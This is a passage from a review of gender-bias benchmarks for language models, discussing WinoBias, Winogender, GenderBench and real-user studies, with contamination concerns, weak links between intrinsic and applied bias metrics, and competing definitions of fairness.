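For most models the average distance was about 0.5. Mentioning gender had a larger effect, around 0.6, than adding an instruction, which had a less regular effect. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, as gender words barely affected it. The shift was away from "he" and mostly toward "they", with a change 0.25 higher for "they" than for "he" and 0.11 higher for "she". Only 1.5% of the texts that used "they" went on to state a gender, so it rarely just postponed the choice. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published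 bias tests, the bias scores changed considerably, and some reversed direction.

Some of this movement is to be expected, because asking for a pronoun is a different request from asking for a word. That difference doesn't as easily explain why a request for a *gendered* pronoun should favor "they", the least gendered of the three. Gao and Kreiss think a model could have learned that neutral pronouns are common in texts about gender bias, and that developers' later training may have strengthened the link. They do not claim that the models recognize a test.

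Gao and Kreiss name WinoBias as an example of this test-like style. A question about a nurse, a surgeon and "she" resembles many published discussions of stereotypes, so a small gap on it could overstate how neutral a model is in ordinary text. However, Gao and Kreiss didn't study questions about whom a pronoun refers to, where the effect may be larger or smaller.

### Test sentences in the training data

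A model may also have seen the test itself. WinoBias and its answers are public, and both versions of a sentence have the same answer. A model that had memorized the answers would have no gap on WinoBias, even if it had one on new sentences.

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, suspected that WinoBias was in the models' training data, so they wrote 15 new sentence patterns. The suspicion is reasonable, but they couldn't confirm it without access to the training data. They also cite a test by Kapoor and Narayanan in which GPT-4 got 26% of the anti-stereotypical WinoBias questions wrong and 8% of the pro-stereotypical ones, which suggests that even if the answers were in its training data, it had not learned them well.

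In one pattern, a doctor phones a nurse because "she" was late, and "she" could be either person. Kotek and her co-authors made four versions of each pattern by swapping the two jobs and the two pronouns, and gave each version to four chatbots three times. On average, the chatbots were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". They mentioned the ambiguity in only 5% of answers.

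The researchers then added names, making Mary the doctor and John the nurse, for example. The pronoun now matched only one person, and the chatbots chose that person 97% to 99% of the time, even though half the sentences went against the stereotype. The same models would therefore have almost no gap on clear sentences and a very large one on unclear ones, so the small number of errors in RoBERTa's Winogender result is less reassuring.

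Kotek and colleagues printed only one of the four versions of each pattern to keep their sentences out of future training data. This offers weak protection because the paper explains how to construct the others. Researchers who can search the training text can check directly for leaked questions, as Gevers and colleagues did for WinoGrande. For most leading models, only the developer can run such a search.

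### From the test to use

Suppose a gap is precise and comes from unfamiliar questions in ordinary wording. It still has to predict something outside the test. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined a similar step, from bias in word embeddings to bias in programs that use them. They measured the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word w and two lists of words, A and B, it calculates

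s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B.

If A contains men's words and B women's words, a positive score for "engineer" means that its embedding is closer to the men's words than to the women's. The researchers strengthened or weakened such associations in many sets of embeddings, trained a program on each set, and checked whether the program's bias rose and fell with the WEAT score. One program resolved pronouns and was tested on WinoBias, and others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. Across hundreds of models, the researchers found no consistent relationship. In pronoun resolution, the WEAT score and bias were moderately correlated for one kind of embedding and uncorrelated for the other. In hate speech detection, they were mostly uncorrelated and sometimes negatively correlated.

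The study shows that a bias score from one level of a system can be a poor guide to the next. It doesn't show that WinoBias fails to predict real use, because it used WinoBias as the measure of bias in an application. Part of the problem was a mismatch between the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with words taken from the application tests themselves. The correlation with WinoBias was then moderate to high, but the correlation with hate speech detection remained close to zero. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero had a WinoBias gap of about 10 F1 points.

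*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) comes closer to testing WinoBias as a predictor. Earlier researchers had found that one measure of association in language models tracked bias in a practical task well, but they had calculated it using that task's own texts. When *Choose Your Lenses* used WinoBias sentences instead, the measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in bias. However, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some association measures correlated strongly with bias in a program that assigns occupations to biographies, though this comparison covered only five models.

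Recent studies of language models find the same weak connection. Abdullah X asked eight models to divide 100 points among universities of different prestige, and among types of school, for a person with a given surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, and Llama 4 Maverick gave them 7 more. The models then scored applicants whose files differed only in surname, and upper-class names made almost no difference. Across models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, which could easily be chance with so few models. The study is about class rather than gender, and its models had strong associations but made fair decisions, which is the reverse of a small test gap followed by unfair treatment.

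*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) gives examples of the reverse. It runs 14 sets of prompts on 12 models and converts the results to a scale on which 0 is the healthiest value. The table shows four of the measures for five models. In the first, the model answers a question that the text leaves open, such as which of two children is good at math. In the other three, it invents a character with a given job, picks the best applicant from a set of résumés, and decides which partner is right in a couple's quarrel.

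| Model | Stereotyped answers | Stereotyped characters | Stereotyped choice of applicants | Favoring one gender in quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o gave no stereotyped answers to the questions, but it followed job stereotypes heavily when it invented characters and did not follow them when it ranked applicants. The columns use different scales, so equal scores in different columns don't mean equal harm, but the contrast within this one model is large. Pikuliak concludes that it is practically impossible to rule out bias in a language model, because some untested situation may always bring it out. Most sets in the suite use a single prompt wording, and some of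 the situations are artificial.

A model's score on one pronoun test may not carry over to another. *The Confidence Trap* compares how confidently models predict "he" or "she" with people's judgments of which pronoun is stereotypical, so a low error means agreement with human stereotypes. Falcon3-7B had an error of 0.215 on the male part of WinoBias and 0.502 on the female part. On GenderLex, a set of sentences that Sabir and Sharma made with ChatGPT-3.5, its error was higher on the male part (0.505) than on the female part (0.363). For Gemma-2-9B on WinoBias, the direction of the gap depended on how the sentences were grouped. Grouping them by people's judgments gave an error of 0.895 for women and 0.067 for men, while grouping them by the model's own predictions gave 0.156 for women and 0.438 for men. A model that very confidently chooses "he" in almost every sentence would produce this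 pattern.

Questions from real users resemble actual use more closely than any of these tests do. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, collected 434 questions about education, jobs, investments and health from public forums and made a male and a female version of each. They compared how varied the vocabulary of the answers was, a rough measure of how much information the answers contained. On average within each topic, none of the four models clearly favored either gender. When the researchers asked each question 50 times per gender, the share of questions with a significant gender difference depended heavily on the model and topic. For health questions, across three measures of vocabulary, this share ranged from 1% to 6% for GPT-4 Turbo, about what chance would produce, and from 30% to 38% for Llama 3.

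The researchers also had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair was more informative, and it usually chose the one for the man. This result is less convincing because, according to the published procedure, the man's answer always came first, and a model that prefers the first text it reads would produce the same result. GPT-4o also picked a winner in at least 93% of pairs, but two answers to an identical question differ too, and the researchers did not measure how often it would pick a winner between those.

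Results also vary among newer models and versions. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 by asking them to guess who would say a stereotyped phrase and to judge moral dilemmas. Their bias differed widely, whereas Pikuliak had found the models of early 2025 very similar. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) found slightly more gender bias in models adapted to medical text than in the originals, so a hospital can't rely on a score from the general version of its model.

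### The case for keeping such tests

A large gap is much more informative than a small one. Rudinger and colleagues say that Winogender can demonstrate gender bias in a system but cannot prove its absence. An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose half of all systems treat men and women unfairly, and the test finds a large gap in 60% of the unfair systems and in 5% of the fair ones. The chance that a system with a large gap is unfair is then

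0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 92%.

For a system with a small gap, the chance is

0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30%.

A small gap is some evidence of fairness because it lowers the probability that a system is unfair, for example from 50% to 30%. The size of the drop depends on what share of unfair systems the benchmark detects, which nobody has measured for Winogender or WinoBias.

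Controlled sentences also help to find the cause of a problem. If a chatbot is told that the doctor phoned the nurse because "she" was late and answers "the nurse", it may be following a stereotype, choosing the last person mentioned, or assuming that nurses are the ones who have to explain themselves. The four versions that Kotek and colleagues use distinguish these habits:

| Sentence | Less powerful person | Object of the verb | Subject of the verb | Gender stereotype |
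|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor phones nurse, "she" | Nurse | Nurse | Doctor | Nurse |
| Nurse phones doctor, "she" | Nurse | Doctor | Nurse | Nurse |
| Doctor phones nurse, "he" | Nurse | Nurse | Doctor | Doctor |
| Nurse phones doctor, "he" | Nurse | Doctor | Nurse | Doctor |

Only the stereotype produces the results in the last column. Forum questions and hiring records rarely come in such sets, so a study of real use may find unequal treatment without showing what causes it. The retraining experiments with Pythia and OLMo 2 likewise needed a fixed set of controlled sentences to show that changing the pronouns in the training text changed the models' behavior.

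Running a fixed set of questions on every new model also records the cases in which models do well. Pikuliak suspects that researchers rarely publish these cases and often adjust their experiments until they find bias.

### Equal scores and unchanged answers

These tests draw on two different ideas of fairness. One requires equal accuracy for both groups:

Acc("he") = Acc("she").

The other requires the answer to stay the same when only the gender changes. If f(x) is the model's answer to a text x, and c(x) is the same text with the other gender, then

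f(x) = f(c(x)) for every x.

If a system gives the same answer to both sentences in every matched pair with one right answer, it is equally accurate for both genders, but it can also be equally accurate when its answers differ. The statistical system that Rudinger and colleagues tested on Winogender was right on 116 of the 240 sentences with "she" (48.3%) and 122 of the 240 with "he" (50.8%). This difference is well within chance, so the system looks fair if judged by equal accuracy. Yet its answers to "he" and "she" differed in 28% of the pairs (about 67). The errors for the two genders fell on different sentences and nearly balanced, as in the bias cancellation that Xie and colleagues describe. UCerF is stricter than a comparison of answers because it also compares how certain the model is of each one.

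When the masculine and feminine texts are not matched, a system can ignore gender and still show a gender gap in accuracy. The program that picks a name at random from a GAP passage was less accurate on feminine passages, which mention more people. Someone who wants to know whether the pronoun itself influences a system should check whether its answers stay the same when only the pronoun changes. Someone who runs a service for readers of women's biographies also needs to know the difference in accuracy, whatever its cause.

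When a question has no correct answer, a benchmark can only compare the model's answers across genders. In Pikuliak's test of couples' quarrels, for example, nobody can say whether the person who does the laundry or the one who cooks is right. The test swaps the man and the woman and checks whether the model still sides with the same argument. The models sided with the woman more often. Some answers should change with gender, so Prabhune and colleagues expect unchanged answers only for questions where gender should not matter, which excludes a request for places where women can shop. They point out that deciding which questions qualify is a matter of judgment.
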